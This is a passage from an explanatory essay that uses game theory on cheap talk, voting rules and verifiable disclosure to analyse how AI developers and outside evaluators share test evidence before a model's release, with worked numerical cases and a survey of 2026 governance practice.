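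The effect on decisions is correspondingly small. The baseline is a vote without talk, which *Jury Verdicts and Preference Diversity* (Gerardi, 2000) analyses for juries whose members don't know one another's preferences. In the two-vote game without talk, only sides with a caution between about 0.31 and 0.88 follow their own signal. Wrongful holds then make up 20.8 per cent of all decisions and wrongful releases 9.0 per cent. With one speaker, wrongful holds fall to 19.7 per cent and wrongful releases rise to 9.3 per cent.

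If both sides could see both signals before voting, the figures would be 17.6 and 5.9 per cent. Talk therefore reduces missed releases but not unsafe ones. A side's expected loss, averaged over all its possible levels of caution, is 0.104 without talk, 0.099 when one side speaks and 0.088 when both signals are known. Having one speaker achieves about a third of the gain from knowing both signals.

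Talk leaves sides with a caution between roughly 0.71 and 0.78 very slightly worse off, because they care about the extra wrongful releases and mostly vote as they would without it.

Most of the remaining error comes from the priorities themselves. Even with one speaker, the sides reach the wrong decision about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single decision-maker that followed its own signal. A very cautious side vetoes good models and a very lenient one ignores its own bad results, even when they share evidence. The comparison is slightly unfair to the two-vote rule because it treats blocking a good model and releasing a bad one as equally serious errors, although the sides do not.

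### Unequal accuracy, and who should speak

The developer usually knows more about the model than the evaluator does. Doraszelski and colleagues find that a small difference in the accuracy of the two sides' signals has no essential effect, but a large one changes how moderate sides behave. If the speaker is much better informed, moderate listeners ignore their own signal and vote as the speaker recommends. If the speaker is much worse informed, moderate speakers ignore their own signal, say "hold" and vote for release, which leaves the decision to the listener.

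Suppose the developer speaks and the evaluator listens, and their tests have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 respectively. About 80 per cent of developers now report honestly, and hearing "release" raises the probability of "safe" from 0.50 to 0.82. The share of evaluators open to persuasion rises to nearly half, and evaluators whose caution is between 0.60 and 0.76 follow the developer's statement whatever their own tests showed.

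In this case, the decisions are exactly the same whichever side speaks, even though only about 20 per cent of evaluators report honestly when the evaluator speaks, and only about 2 per cent of developers ever change their vote in response. Doraszelski and colleagues prove that this holds for any pair of accuracies. Every informative equilibrium with one side as speaker has a matching one with the other side as speaker. Each kind of error is as frequent in one as in the other, and each side is equally well off in both.

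The reason is easier to see if each side's position, given its caution and its signal, falls into one of three grades:

- A keen speaker says "release" and votes for it, and a keen listener votes for release whatever it hears.
- A willing speaker says "hold" but votes for release, and a willing listener votes for release only if the speaker recommends it.
- An unwilling side votes to hold.

The model is released if neither side is unwilling and at least one is keen, regardless of who speaks. A keen speaker can get a willing listener to approve by recommending release, and a keen listener can approve despite a willing speaker's warning. Each side keeps the same cutoffs for being unwilling, willing or keen when the roles change, so the same combinations of caution and signals lead to release.

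Doraszelski and colleagues describe talk and votes as "perfect substitutes" because any evidence that the statement leaves out reaches the decision through the votes. Even if a poorly informed evaluator does all the talking, the decision can still reflect what the developer knows, because the developer votes. The amount of information shared in the talks is therefore a poor guide to how much informs the decision.

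This result compares the expected outcomes of two games in which each side already has its evidence, so it doesn't cover an evaluator that would use the developer's answers to choose better tests. It also requires both sides to have a vote, because an evaluator without one can contribute what it found only by talking.

When the speaker's evidence is very accurate, its information can reach the decision through its statement or its vote. If the evidence is perfect, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker tells the truth and every listener does as it says. But in the equilibrium that Doraszelski and colleagues find by making the speaker's accuracy approach certainty, listeners with a caution below one half ignore the statement and always vote for release, so the decision depends on the speaker's vote. More cautious listeners follow the statement, and the decision is correct in either case.

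### When both sides speak

Talks before a release usually run in both directions. Doraszelski and colleagues also analyse two-way talk, in which equally accurate sides speak simultaneously, hear each other, and then vote. They find three classes of informative equilibrium, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Classes 0 and 1 use different messages but lead to the same decisions. In class 2, both sides reveal something, but the decisions are the same as in the game with a single speaker.

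In class 1, with an accuracy of 0.8 and uniform caution, the cutoffs are about 0.15, 0.21, 0.37, 0.75, 0.81 and 0.90. "Follows" in the table means that a side votes for whichever option the other side said, "release" or "hold".

| Caution | After a safe signal | After an unsafe signal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | says "release", votes release | says "release", votes release |
| 0.15 to 0.21 | says "release", votes release | says "release", follows |
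| 0.21 to 0.37 | says "release", votes release | says "hold", follows |
| 0.37 to 0.75 | says "release", votes release | says "hold", votes hold |
| 0.75 to 0.81 | says "release", follows | says "hold", votes hold |
| 0.81 to 0.90 | says "hold", follows | says "hold", votes hold |
| Above 0.90 | says "hold", votes hold | says "hold", votes hold |

A developer with a caution of 0.18 and an unsafe signal hides its bad result by saying "release", but votes for release only if the evaluator has also said "release". It makes the misleading statement to push a hesitant evaluator towards approval, and the condition on its own vote protects it from approving a dangerous model just because that statement won the evaluator's vote. About 6 per cent of sides behave this way after an unsafe signal. Sides with a caution between 0.81 and 0.90 say "hold" despite a safe signal and then vote as the other side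 recommends.

Two-way talk can weaken honesty between these sides because each can mislead the other and then correct for it with a better-informed vote. The equilibrium still holds because the other side may be misleading it in the same way, which makes the correction unreliable. Overall, about 60 per cent of sides still report their evidence truthfully, roughly the same share as among single speakers.

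When both sides can speak, they can express four grades of support for release, one more than with a single speaker. A side gets 3 points if it says "release" and votes for release regardless, 2 if it says "release" and then follows the other side's message, 1 if it says "hold" and then follows the other side's message, and 0 if it votes to hold. The model is released when the two sides together have at least 4 points. Talk in this game therefore works much like a more detailed ballot on which the sides can record how strongly they favour release. The results show that going from three grades to four adds less value than going from a yes-or-no vote to three.

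| Arrangement | Wrongful release | Wrongful hold | Average expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes without talk | 9.0% | 20.8% | 0.104 |
| One side speaks | 9.3% | 19.7% | 0.099 |
| Both sides speak | 9.3% | 19.6% | 0.098 |
| Both signals known to both sides | 5.9% | 17.6% | 0.088 |

Doraszelski and colleagues ran the comparison at accuracies from 0.5 to 1, also with uniform caution. Talk always reduced the average loss, but by less than 0.01, and the second speaker added less than the first. The gain disappears toward both ends of the range. Almost every side votes by its priorities alone when evidence is nearly worthless, so there is nothing to share. With nearly perfect evidence, almost every side reports honestly, but each already knows the answer.

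The paper calculates the benefit of talk for one distribution and doesn't prove it in general. The abstract of an April 2001 draft stated without qualification that communication is beneficial, but the published abstract leaves this out, and the published text presents the gains as a numerical example. The paper also doesn't prove that each class contains only one equilibrium, although its calculations found no second one. The equilibrium in which nobody listens still exists, so two sides could meet all the conditions for informative talk and still gain nothing from it.

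### How well the assumptions fit a release decision

Drawing both sides' levels of caution from the same distribution assumes that, before the talks begin, the developer is as likely as the evaluator to be the stricter one. This assumption fits two executives who have just met better than it fits a developer and an evaluator, because it is public knowledge that the developer earns money from a release and the evaluator usually doesn't.

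However, the evaluator only partly knows the developer's preference. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI releases, treats costs such as the cost of delay as specific to each laboratory and release and not directly observable, so it runs its game over a range of values. An evaluator may be confident that a developer generally favours release without knowing how much it wants this particular one.

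How honestly the developer speaks depends on what the evaluator knows about its priorities. The equilibrium conditions can be solved again for a developer that everyone expects to favour release. Its caution is known to be below 0.5, with every value in that range equally likely, while the evaluator's could still be anything from 0 to 1. The developer speaks, and both signals have an accuracy of 0.8. A developer with a safe signal now always says "release". So does a developer with an unsafe signal if its caution is below about 0.25, as it is for half of all developers. Hearing "release" therefore tells the evaluator little, raising the probability of "safe" only from 0.50 to 0.60. Hearing "hold" lowers it to 0.20, and this warning is completely credible because only a developer with an unsafe signal gives it.

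If everyone also knows that the evaluator's caution is above 0.5, the developer's statement conveys nothing that could change a vote, however unsure the two sides are about each other within those ranges. As in Case 2, such an evaluator never approves after its own unsafe signal, so the developer's statement can matter only when the evaluator's signal is safe. Every developer with a caution below 0.5 therefore says "release", since there is no longer a lenient evaluator that an honest developer would be afraid of persuading.

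The hopeful result therefore requires more than uncertainty about the other side's priorities. The developer must also think the evaluator might approve a model despite the evaluator's own bad test results. If the evaluator has a firm reputation for never doing so, a lenient developer loses its reason to be honest, even though most people would want an evaluator to be that strict. This conclusion assumes that both sides' evidence is equally accurate. A developer with much better evidence than the evaluator may still have a reason to report its own bad results.

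The negative half of the paper's conclusion, that complete honesty fails, is more robust. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* treats this failure between two sides as a special case of its theorem about unanimity. The theorem doesn't require the two sides to be alike and allows any probabilities for the members' priorities, provided that every combination of priorities and evidence is possible. It therefore covers a developer that is probably, but not certainly, the more lenient side. It also holds when the priorities are known. The theorem shows only that some evidence stays hidden, and the paper leaves open how much evidence is shared when debate is partly informative.

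They also argue that, under any voting rule, people with different priorities can share everything only if those priorities are not common knowledge. They conclude that requiring people to declare their biases before a debate hinders the sharing of evidence. For a developer and an evaluator, the effect of such a declaration depends on what it reveals. The two could speak freely if it showed that they would make the same choice whatever the evidence. But if it showed that the developer's caution was 0.3 and the evaluator's 0.7, it would remove the uncertainty that had kept some developers honest.

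The restriction to a single word is another simplification, since a developer can give long answers to a questionnaire and the evaluator can ask further questions. *Deliberative Voting* allows any procedure, including several rounds of talk and private messages, and cautions that different procedures may lead to different outcomes. The small gains that Doraszelski and colleagues calculate apply to one exchange of one-word statements, and a longer exchange might do better. However, *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) studies a party that needs everyone's consent and can commit in advance to a test but not to reporting the result truthfully. The paper offers this as an explanation for why simple two-outcome tests are so widespread, even where the possible decisions and the parties' priorities are far more complicated.

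## How the allocation of votes changes what is said

A longer exchange may convey more than a single word, but what the developer and evaluator say also depends on who votes afterwards. If both must approve the release, each has a veto. The evaluator might instead advise a developer that decides alone, or both might sit on a panel with other members. These arrangements differ in whose statements can affect the release and in what a speaker gains by misleading.

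### When the evaluator only advises

If the developer decides alone, it has no vote to win by what it tells the evaluator. It may still care what the evaluator concludes, particularly if the evaluator can publish. The evaluator's evidence can affect the decision only through what the evaluator tells the developer.

The three pairs of caution levels used earlier show the difference, again with an accuracy of 0.8 on each side.

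In Case 1, with cautions of 0.55 and 0.8, both sides want a release only when both signals are safe, so the evaluator reports honestly and the developer follows the report. Without the report, the developer would release whenever its own signal was safe, and each side's expected loss would be 0.10. The report reduces the developer's expected loss to 0.092 and the evaluator's to 0.052. Under joint approval, honest reporting changed nothing because the votes already reflected the evidence.

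In Case 2, the developer's caution is 0.3 and the evaluator's is 0.7. A developer with a safe signal releases whatever the evaluator says, since even a conflicting report leaves the probability of "safe" at 0.50. The evaluator's report therefore matters only if the developer's signal is unsafe. If the evaluator then reported "safe", the developer would release at a probability of 0.50, which the evaluator doesn't want, so the evaluator says "unsafe" after either test result. The developer expects this and relies on its own signal.

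Under joint approval, the developer was the side tempted to mislead, and it did so by overstating safety. When the evaluator only advises, the evaluator is tempted to overstate danger.

The evaluator's advice fails in the same way in Case 3, where the evaluator's caution is 0.85. The developer no longer needs the evaluator's approval, so the developer's loss falls from 0.35 to 0.10. The evaluator's loss rises from 0.075 to 0.10.

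| Cautions (developer, evaluator) | Joint approval: release when | Losses | Developer decides: release when | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: 0.55, 0.8 | both signals are safe | 0.092, 0.052 | both signals are safe | 0.092, 0.052 |
| Case 2: 0.3, 0.7 | evaluator's signal is safe | 0.100, 0.100 | developer's signal is safe | 0.100, 0.100 |
| Case 3: 0.3, 0.85 | never | 0.350, 0.075 | developer's signal is safe | 0.100, 0.100 |

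Biased advice can be more useful when the evidence is finer than "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose the evaluator's tests give it a probability that the model is safe, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the developer has no evidence of its own. The developer's caution is 0.3 and the evaluator's is 0.5. The evaluator advises "hold" whenever its probability is below 0.5. This advice tells the developer only that the probability is between 0 and 0.5. The average over that range is 0.25, which is below the developer's caution of 0.3, so the developer holds.

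The evaluator gets the decision it wants every time, even when its figure is between 0.3 and 0.5 and the developer would have released the model if it had known the figure. The developer still benefits from listening. Without the advice it would release every model, with an expected loss of 0.15, and the advice reduces this to 0.125.

An evaluator with a caution of 0.7 would say "hold" whenever its probability was below 0.7. Its probability would average 0.35 over that range, so the developer would release anyway. In this example, warnings have no effect once the evaluator is more than twice as cautious as the developer. Such an evaluator would have more influence if it could commit to warning less often.

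### Why biased advice is vague

Some release decisions are a matter of degree, such as how long to restrict a model to trusted users before everyone gets it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses advice about such decisions. A sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The paper shows that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the fact lies in.

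In the standard textbook example, the fact *t* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The receiver chooses an action *y* and loses (*y* − *t*)², so it wants *y* to equal *t*. The sender loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)², so it wants *y* to exceed *t* by a fixed amount *b*, its bias. For example, *t* could be the risk that the evaluator has measured and *y* the length of the restriction that the developer chooses, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If *b* is 0.1, the evaluator always wants a slightly longer restriction than the developer does.

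The developer can't rely on exact reports, because if it believed every figure, an evaluator that had measured 0.5 would report 0.6. If the developer expected this and subtracted 0.1, the evaluator would add more.

Two broad reports do work. The evaluator says "low risk" if *t* is below some cutoff *a* and "high risk" if it is above. The developer responds with the average of the range, which is *a*/2 or (1 + *a*)/2. An evaluator exactly at the cutoff must find the two responses equally good, so the action it wants, *a* + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

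*a* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*a*)/4,

which gives *a* = 0.3. The developer therefore chooses 0.15 after "low risk" and 0.65 after "high risk". An evaluator that has measured 0.2 would like 0.3. The honest report misses this by 0.15 and the dishonest one by 0.35, so it tells the truth. It would gladly exaggerate a little, but neither report lets it do so.

When the speaker is biased towards caution, "high risk" covers 70 per cent of cases and "low risk" only 30 per cent, so a warning is less precise than a reassurance.

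With *N* reports, each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, and the arrangement is possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven different reports, a bias of 0.05 allows three, and a bias of 0.1 allows two. A bias of 0.25 or more leaves only babbling, in which reports convey no information. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.

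At a bias of 0.1, talk reduces the developer's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the evaluator's from 0.093 to 0.041. If the evaluator could commit to reporting the exact figure, the developer's loss would be 0 and the evaluator's 0.01. The evaluator's bias therefore hurts the evaluator itself, because the developer allows for the bias even when the evaluator would rather be believed.

Statements that cost something can convey more. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes conditions under which a sender can reveal everything despite a conflict of interest, because sending a strong signal is easier for a sender with better news. A warranty is one example in the paper, since a firm that makes good products expects to pay out less. A developer could similarly promise compensation for accidents, and it would expect to pay more if it knew the model was unsafe. However, senders with good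 news generally have to spend more on the signal than they would if the receiver already knew the truth.

### How a vote changes an adviser's incentives

Doraszelski and colleagues pointed out that an adviser with a vote may have less reason to be honest. The effect can be large. Suppose a developer with a caution of 0.3 and an unsafe signal advises a government agency that has its own test results and decides alone. The developer thinks the agency's caution is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and all signals have an accuracy of 0.8.

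A false report of "safe" changes the agency's decision in two situations:

- If the agency is the cautious kind and has a safe signal, the lie leads to a release that the developer wants. The probability of this is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, and the release reduces the developer's expected loss by 0.20.
- If the agency is the lenient kind and has an unsafe signal, the lie leads to a release that the developer would regret. The probability of this is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, and the release increases the developer's expected loss by 0.24.

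On average, the developer would gain 0.032 and lose 0.082 from the lie, so it tells the truth. It would gain nothing by lying to an agency that it knew to be as lenient as itself.

If the developer also has a vote and the agency honestly announces its signal during the talks, the developer still gains 0.032 from lying. But it no longer loses anything by lying, because it can vote to hold if the agency announces "unsafe". The developer therefore says "safe" whatever its test results.

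When release requires both sides' approval, a speaker can more safely understate a model's danger, because it can still block the release with its own vote. Joint approval doesn't make it safer to overstate the danger, because the other side may then vote to hold a model that the speaker would like to release, and the speaker's own vote can't reverse that.

### Panels with several votes

On a panel that decides by majority, a member who gives false reassurance cannot count on blocking a bad release afterwards. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen show how this can make full honesty possible. Their example uses three jurors, but it applies directly to a release decision. Each of the three members has one signal. Lenient members want a release if at least one signal is safe, while cautious members want one only if all three are. Each member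 is cautious with probability *h*, and nobody knows which kind the others are. The members announce their signals in a straw poll and then vote.

Under majority rule, a lenient member who has an unsafe signal and expects the others to be honest can change the result by saying "safe" in two situations. If both other members are cautious and have safe signals, the lie leads to a release that the speaker wants. If both are lenient and have unsafe signals, the lie persuades them to release a model that nobody on the panel would release if they knew all three signals.

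At an accuracy of 0.8, a member with an unsafe signal puts the chance that both other signals are safe at 16 per cent and the chance that both are unsafe at 52 per cent. The example treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, so honesty is best if

(1 − *h*)² × 0.52 ≥ *h*² × 0.16,

which means that *h* can be at most 0.64. A cautious member with a safe signal has the opposite temptation and stays honest if *h* is at least 0.36. Between these values everyone can tell the truth, and the panel decides with all the evidence in front of it.

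Under unanimity, the lenient member can block the release it would regret. Lying can then only help it, so the member lies whatever the value of *h*. Austen-Smith and Feddersen contrast this with the common intuition that people share the most information when the rules force them to agree.

Their general theorem doesn't depend on this example. It assumes that every combination of priorities and signals is possible, that all members would approve a release on some evidence, and that everyone agrees which way each piece of evidence points. The last assumption excludes the case of the hawk and the doves, where the effect of one signal depended on the others. The theorem also implies that a panel able to share everything under unanimity could do so under any other threshold. A panel able to share everything under another threshold may not be able to do so under unanimity. The paper shows that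 majority rule can support full honesty in some settings, but not that it usually does.

Adding a third vote may not make a developer and an evaluator more honest if their priorities are well known. In the original example, majority rule makes the members honest only because each of them might be speaking to two others who share its priorities. Suppose instead that everyone knows the developer is lenient and the evaluator is cautious, and only the third member's caution is uncertain. Even under majority rule, the developer can then say "safe" without risk of misleading two other lenient members, because the evaluator isn't lenient. The evaluator can likewise exaggerate danger, because the developer isn't cautious and so the other two members can't both be.

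#### Why the exact threshold may not matter

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv study which outcomes each voting rule allows when members can talk in any way they like. They define an outcome as the probability of each decision for every combination of the members' evidence and priorities. They prove that on a panel of *n* ≥ 3 members, every rule requiring between 2 and *n* − 1 votes for release allows the same set of outcomes.

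The proof takes any outcome that is possible under one of these rules and reproduces it under another:

1. The members report their evidence and priorities to an impartial mediator.
2. The mediator works out which decision the original arrangement would have produced, and recommends that everyone vote for it.
3. If all the others follow the recommendation, one member's vote can't change the result, so nobody gains by disobeying.
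4. A member's reasons for reporting honestly depend only on how its report affects the decision. The new arrangement leaves that unchanged, so the reports stay honest.

The third step fails under unanimity because any member can block release. A member will therefore follow a recommendation to release only if its probability of "safe", given its own evidence and the mediator's recommendation, exceeds its caution. This extra condition can only rule out outcomes, so unanimity allows no outcomes that the other rules don't, and sometimes allows fewer.

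One of the paper's examples, translated into a release decision, has a panel of four with an accuracy of 0.75. Two members have a caution of 0.4 and the other two 0.6. The planned outcome is to release the model if at least two of the first three members have safe signals.

If a release needs two votes, the panel can do this without talking. The first three members vote according to their signals, and the fourth, who has a caution of 0.6, always votes to hold. If a release needs three votes, the fourth would have to approve every time. But when its own signal is unsafe and its vote is pivotal, the probability of "safe" is only 0.50, so it refuses to approve. With a mediator, the plan works under either rule. The fourth member can infer from a recommendation to release that at least two others had safe signals, so the probability of "safe" is at least 0.64 even if its own signal is unsafe.

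The panel can use one round of public statements instead of a mediator. Two members also announce random numbers, which settle any part of the plan left to chance.

The result is less practical than it may sound, because members sometimes vote for decisions they oppose. *Putting Your Ballot Where Your Mouth Is* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example with four members, two of whom always prefer acquittal. When the mediator recommends conviction, each of these two votes for it anyway, because the other three votes are enough to convict.

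*Deliberative Voting* deals with this objection by excluding votes that could hurt a member and never help it. The rules then remain equivalent if each member's choice could depend on what the others know, and if its own evidence sometimes matters. These conditions are mild, since with twelve members and an accuracy of two-thirds they allow any caution from about 0.001 to 0.999. But they exclude members who have already made up their minds. If nine of twelve members always wanted to hold and three always wanted to release, the threshold would determine the outcome and talk would make no difference.

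The theorem also shows only which outcomes are possible, not which are likely. Under any of these rules, panel members may exchange messages that convey no information, and changing the threshold could still affect which of the possible outcomes they settle on.

#### What remains with two parties

With two voters, a release can require both votes, which lets either side block it, or only one, which lets either side force it. Both rules are forms of unanimity, since the second requires both sides to agree to withhold the release, so there are no intermediate rules to compare under the equivalence theorem.

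Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theorem applies to two members, so requiring joint approval rules out full honesty between a developer and an evaluator that might disagree. If one vote were enough for release, the temptation to mislead would shift to the more cautious side. It could exaggerate the danger to stop the other side from voting for release, then vote for release if the other side's evidence was good.

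Both sides have this protection unless one of them decides alone. Case 2 shows that honesty can fail even then, but an adviser without a vote at least bears the consequences of what it says.

### Who decides on releases in 2026

AI developers generally make the final decision on release, under rules they have written. *The Oracle's Gambit* describes the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as sets of capability thresholds at which the company must add safeguards or withhold the model. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) also note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that leading developers have tied their deployment decisions to internal thresholds. An outside evaluator may find evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, but the developer decides whether to accept that finding and can also change the framework.

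Governments can require testing or disclosure without taking part in the release decision. According to Dave and colleagues, companies must run standardised evaluations of any general-purpose model that the EU AI Act treats as a systemic risk, while US policy required developers to report information until 2025. The US clearance of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 came closer to a second vote on release, but the framework was voluntary, so the government's influence depended on OpenAI's willingness to take part.

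None of these arrangements gives an outside evaluator a veto, and no public record shows a developer granting one. Current practice is therefore closer to the model in which the evaluator advises than to joint approval. Under that model, a developer should worry about an evaluator overstating risk, although an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to understate it. The developer can still influence what the evaluator tells others, as OpenAI did by sharing its benchmark scores with METR.

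Joint approval would describe the decision more accurately if a law or contract required an evaluator's consent for release. That requirement would protect the public from some releases that a lenient developer would otherwise make, but it could make the developer's statements less reliable. In Case 3, the evaluator's veto reduces wrongful releases from 10 per cent of all decisions to none, but it also stops the release of every safe model.

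### Recent game models of AI release and oversight

Three recent models of AI release and oversight cover other parts of the problem, but none includes statements made before a joint vote. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) describes the choices of developers, regulators, commentators and users. Developers choose whether to build safe systems, and regulators choose whether to pay for effective enforcement. Commentators can pay to investigate before making a recommendation or make one without investigating, and users decide whether to follow the recommendation.

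These recommendations are the closest thing to strategic advice in the three models. But a commentator is rewarded for being right, so it chooses how much effort to make, not whether to misreport what it has found. The researchers also ran a single round of the game with language models in the four roles, which couldn't communicate with one another.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates a market with six model providers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media organisation, funders and 51 groups of consumers. Each participant sees only some of the information. Providers, for example, don't know exactly how each benchmark weights different skills and infer the weights from their scores. Dave and colleagues used the simulation to test whether keeping benchmark questions and weights private made scores a better guide to user satisfaction. Scores became a better guide on most benchmarks and a worse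 one on a few. The evaluator publishes scores according to a fixed formula, so it can't exaggerate or hide its results.

*The Oracle's Gambit* comes closest to the release decision. In it, a laboratory chooses when to give a new model to software defenders and when to give it to everyone, including attackers. Defenders must find a flaw, then write, test and distribute a patch, while attackers need only a working exploit. If both sides get the model at once, neither gains a head start. If the laboratory withholds it from both, they keep using the previous generation.

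The paper estimates attackers' and defenders' capabilities with a panel of language models and finds that giving defenders early access is best for both them and the laboratory across the range it tested. The game has no evaluator, and the defender can observe the attacker's progress perfectly. If an evaluator privately knew how useful the model was to attackers and wanted a longer head start for defenders than the laboratory did, its advice about timing would raise the problem that Crawford and Sobel studied, and the laboratory could expect only a rough indication of the risk.

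## Statements that can be checked

In the games so far, the listener couldn't check the speaker's statements. A developer can often provide evidence, for example by handing over the logs of a test or letting the evaluator run the test again. A statement is verifiable if the listener can check the evidence behind it. The speaker then can't pass off a bad result as a good one, but it can still withhold the evidence, and the listener has to decide what to infer when it does.

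### Why silence can give a speaker away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to a buyer. Both showed that a speaker in the seller's position may end up revealing everything.

The same argument applies to a developer whose tests give a probability that its model is safe, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The evaluator knows that the developer has this figure but not what it is. The higher the evaluator's estimate, the sooner it lets the model out of restricted access, so the developer always wants the estimate to be higher. The argument then runs as follows:

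1. Suppose every developer stays silent. The evaluator assumes the average figure, 0.50.
2. A developer with a figure above 0.50 does better to show it.
3. Silence now comes only from developers with figures below 0.50, so the evaluator's estimate after silence falls to 0.25.
4. Developers with figures between 0.25 and 0.50 now do better to show theirs, and the estimate after silence falls to 0.125.
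5. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible figure has nothing to gain by showing it.

Economists call this unravelling. The evaluator doesn't need the power to demand documents, because it can assume the worst about whatever the developer leaves out. But this argument holds only if showing the evidence costs nothing, every improvement in the evaluator's opinion benefits the developer, and the evaluator knows that the evidence exists.

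*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the last condition. In its model, investors don't know whether a company's manager has received any news, and a manager who has received none can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news.

Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the developer has a figure. In equilibrium, developers show any figure above one third and hide the rest. Half of the silent developers have no figure, and their models are safe with an average probability of 0.50. The other half are hiding figures that average 0.17. The evaluator's estimate after silence is therefore 0.33, so a developer with a lower figure does better by staying silent. Even if the chance that the developer has a figure is 96 per cent, developers hide the worst sixth of results.

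### When evidence comes out before a vote

In a vote, unlike in the seller's problem, the developer benefits from a better opinion of the model only if it changes the evaluator's vote. This difference matters in the two cases where cheap talk failed. As before, each side's accuracy is 0.8, the developer's caution is 0.3, and both must approve the release, but the developer can now prove what its signal was.

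An evaluator with a caution of 0.85 won't approve on its own safe signal alone, but a developer with safe evidence can now get its approval by showing that evidence. A developer with unsafe evidence has nothing useful to show. The model is therefore released when both signals are safe, and the developer's expected loss falls from 0.35 to 0.132. The whole gain comes from cases where the developer's evidence is safe and showing it cuts the expected loss from 0.56 to 0.124. In those cases, the developer would accept a considerable loss of confidentiality.

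If the evaluator's caution is 0.7, it approves whenever its own signal is safe. Evidence of safety from the developer doesn't change any vote, because an evaluator with an unsafe signal would still put the probability of safety at only 0.50. The developer gains nothing by sharing that evidence, so silence from every developer is stable.

It is also stable for every developer with safe evidence to disclose it. An evaluator would then infer from silence that the developer's evidence was unsafe, and one with a safe signal would put the probability of "safe" at 0.50 and vote to hold the release. Which pattern occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. Silent developers still get approval unless more than about 61 per cent of developers with safe evidence disclose it.

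| Evaluator's caution | Developer's behaviour | Release when | Developer's loss | Evaluator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | has no way to prove its evidence | never | 0.350 | 0.075 |
| 0.85 | shows safe evidence | both signals are safe | 0.132 | 0.044 |
| 0.7 | stays silent | evaluator's signal is safe | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.7 | shows safe evidence | both signals are safe | 0.132 | 0.068 |

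Developers are therefore sure to disclose checkable evidence only if the evaluator refuses approval when they stay silent. An evaluator with a caution of 0.7 can commit in advance to a rule of "no evidence, no approval", which reduces its expected loss from 0.10 to 0.068. This commitment is hardest to keep at the start, when developers stay silent whatever they know and an evaluator with a safe signal would rather approve than enforce its rule. Once developers with safe evidence begin to show it, silence suggests that the model is unsafe, and the evaluator would refuse even without the commitment.

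The developer has reason to resist the rule, because it would stop the releases the developer wants when its own signal is unsafe and the evaluator's is safe. If the rule were in force, the developer would comply, since showing nothing would mean no releases and a loss of 0.35. Its best chance is to keep the rule from being adopted, perhaps by arguing that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The evaluator would find that argument hard to judge, because a developer with safe results has trade secrets too.

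A little doubt about how strict the evaluator is can have the same effect as the rule. If the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the evaluator's caution is 0.85 rather than 0.7, showing safe evidence has an expected benefit of about 0.044, and the developer shows it if the cost is lower than that. Both kinds of evaluator then treat silence as suspicious. Although a reputation for strictness took away a lenient developer's reason to be honest in cheap talk, strictness gives developers a reason to share good results when the evidence can be checked. The evaluator can then draw its own conclusion about the rest.

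The rule has a cost if some developers really have no evidence. Let *e* be the probability that the developer has some. Under the rule, the expected loss of an evaluator with a caution of 0.7 is

0.7 × 0.02*e* + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.32*e*) = 0.15 − 0.082*e*.

This is below 0.10 only if *e* is greater than about 0.61. If evidence is rarer than that, the evaluator does better by relying on its own tests than by refusing every developer that shows no evidence. However, the rule may make evidence more common. Without the rule, a developer with a caution of 0.3 votes for release whatever its tests show, so within this model it has no reason to pay for them.

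### Choosing which results to show

Real developers have many results and can show the best ones. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each with an accuracy of 0.8 and independent errors, and shows the evaluator only one "safe" result. If the developer had run only that test, the result would multiply the odds that the model is safe by four. But at least one of five tests will give a "safe" result almost every time for a safe model and 67 per cent of the time for an unsafe one, so a "safe" result picked from the five multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. The evaluator could therefore be misled even after checking the result thoroughly.

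An evaluator that knows there were five tests can treat the four missing results as unsafe, which gives the developer a reason to show any safe ones. If the evaluator doesn't know how many tests there were, it is in the same position as Dye's investors. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) mentions a developer that privately tried 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the top score. MINT Research's digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* identifies the developer as Meta.

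### What makes a safety claim checkable

A summary score is hard to check on its own. The raw logs of a test contain the prompts and the model's answers, so an evaluator can see whether the model failed a dangerous task, refused it or cheated. An evaluator can check more by running the test itself, but to do this properly it needs to know the settings and which version of the model the developer tested. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators need lasting access to the same version. This access makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs.

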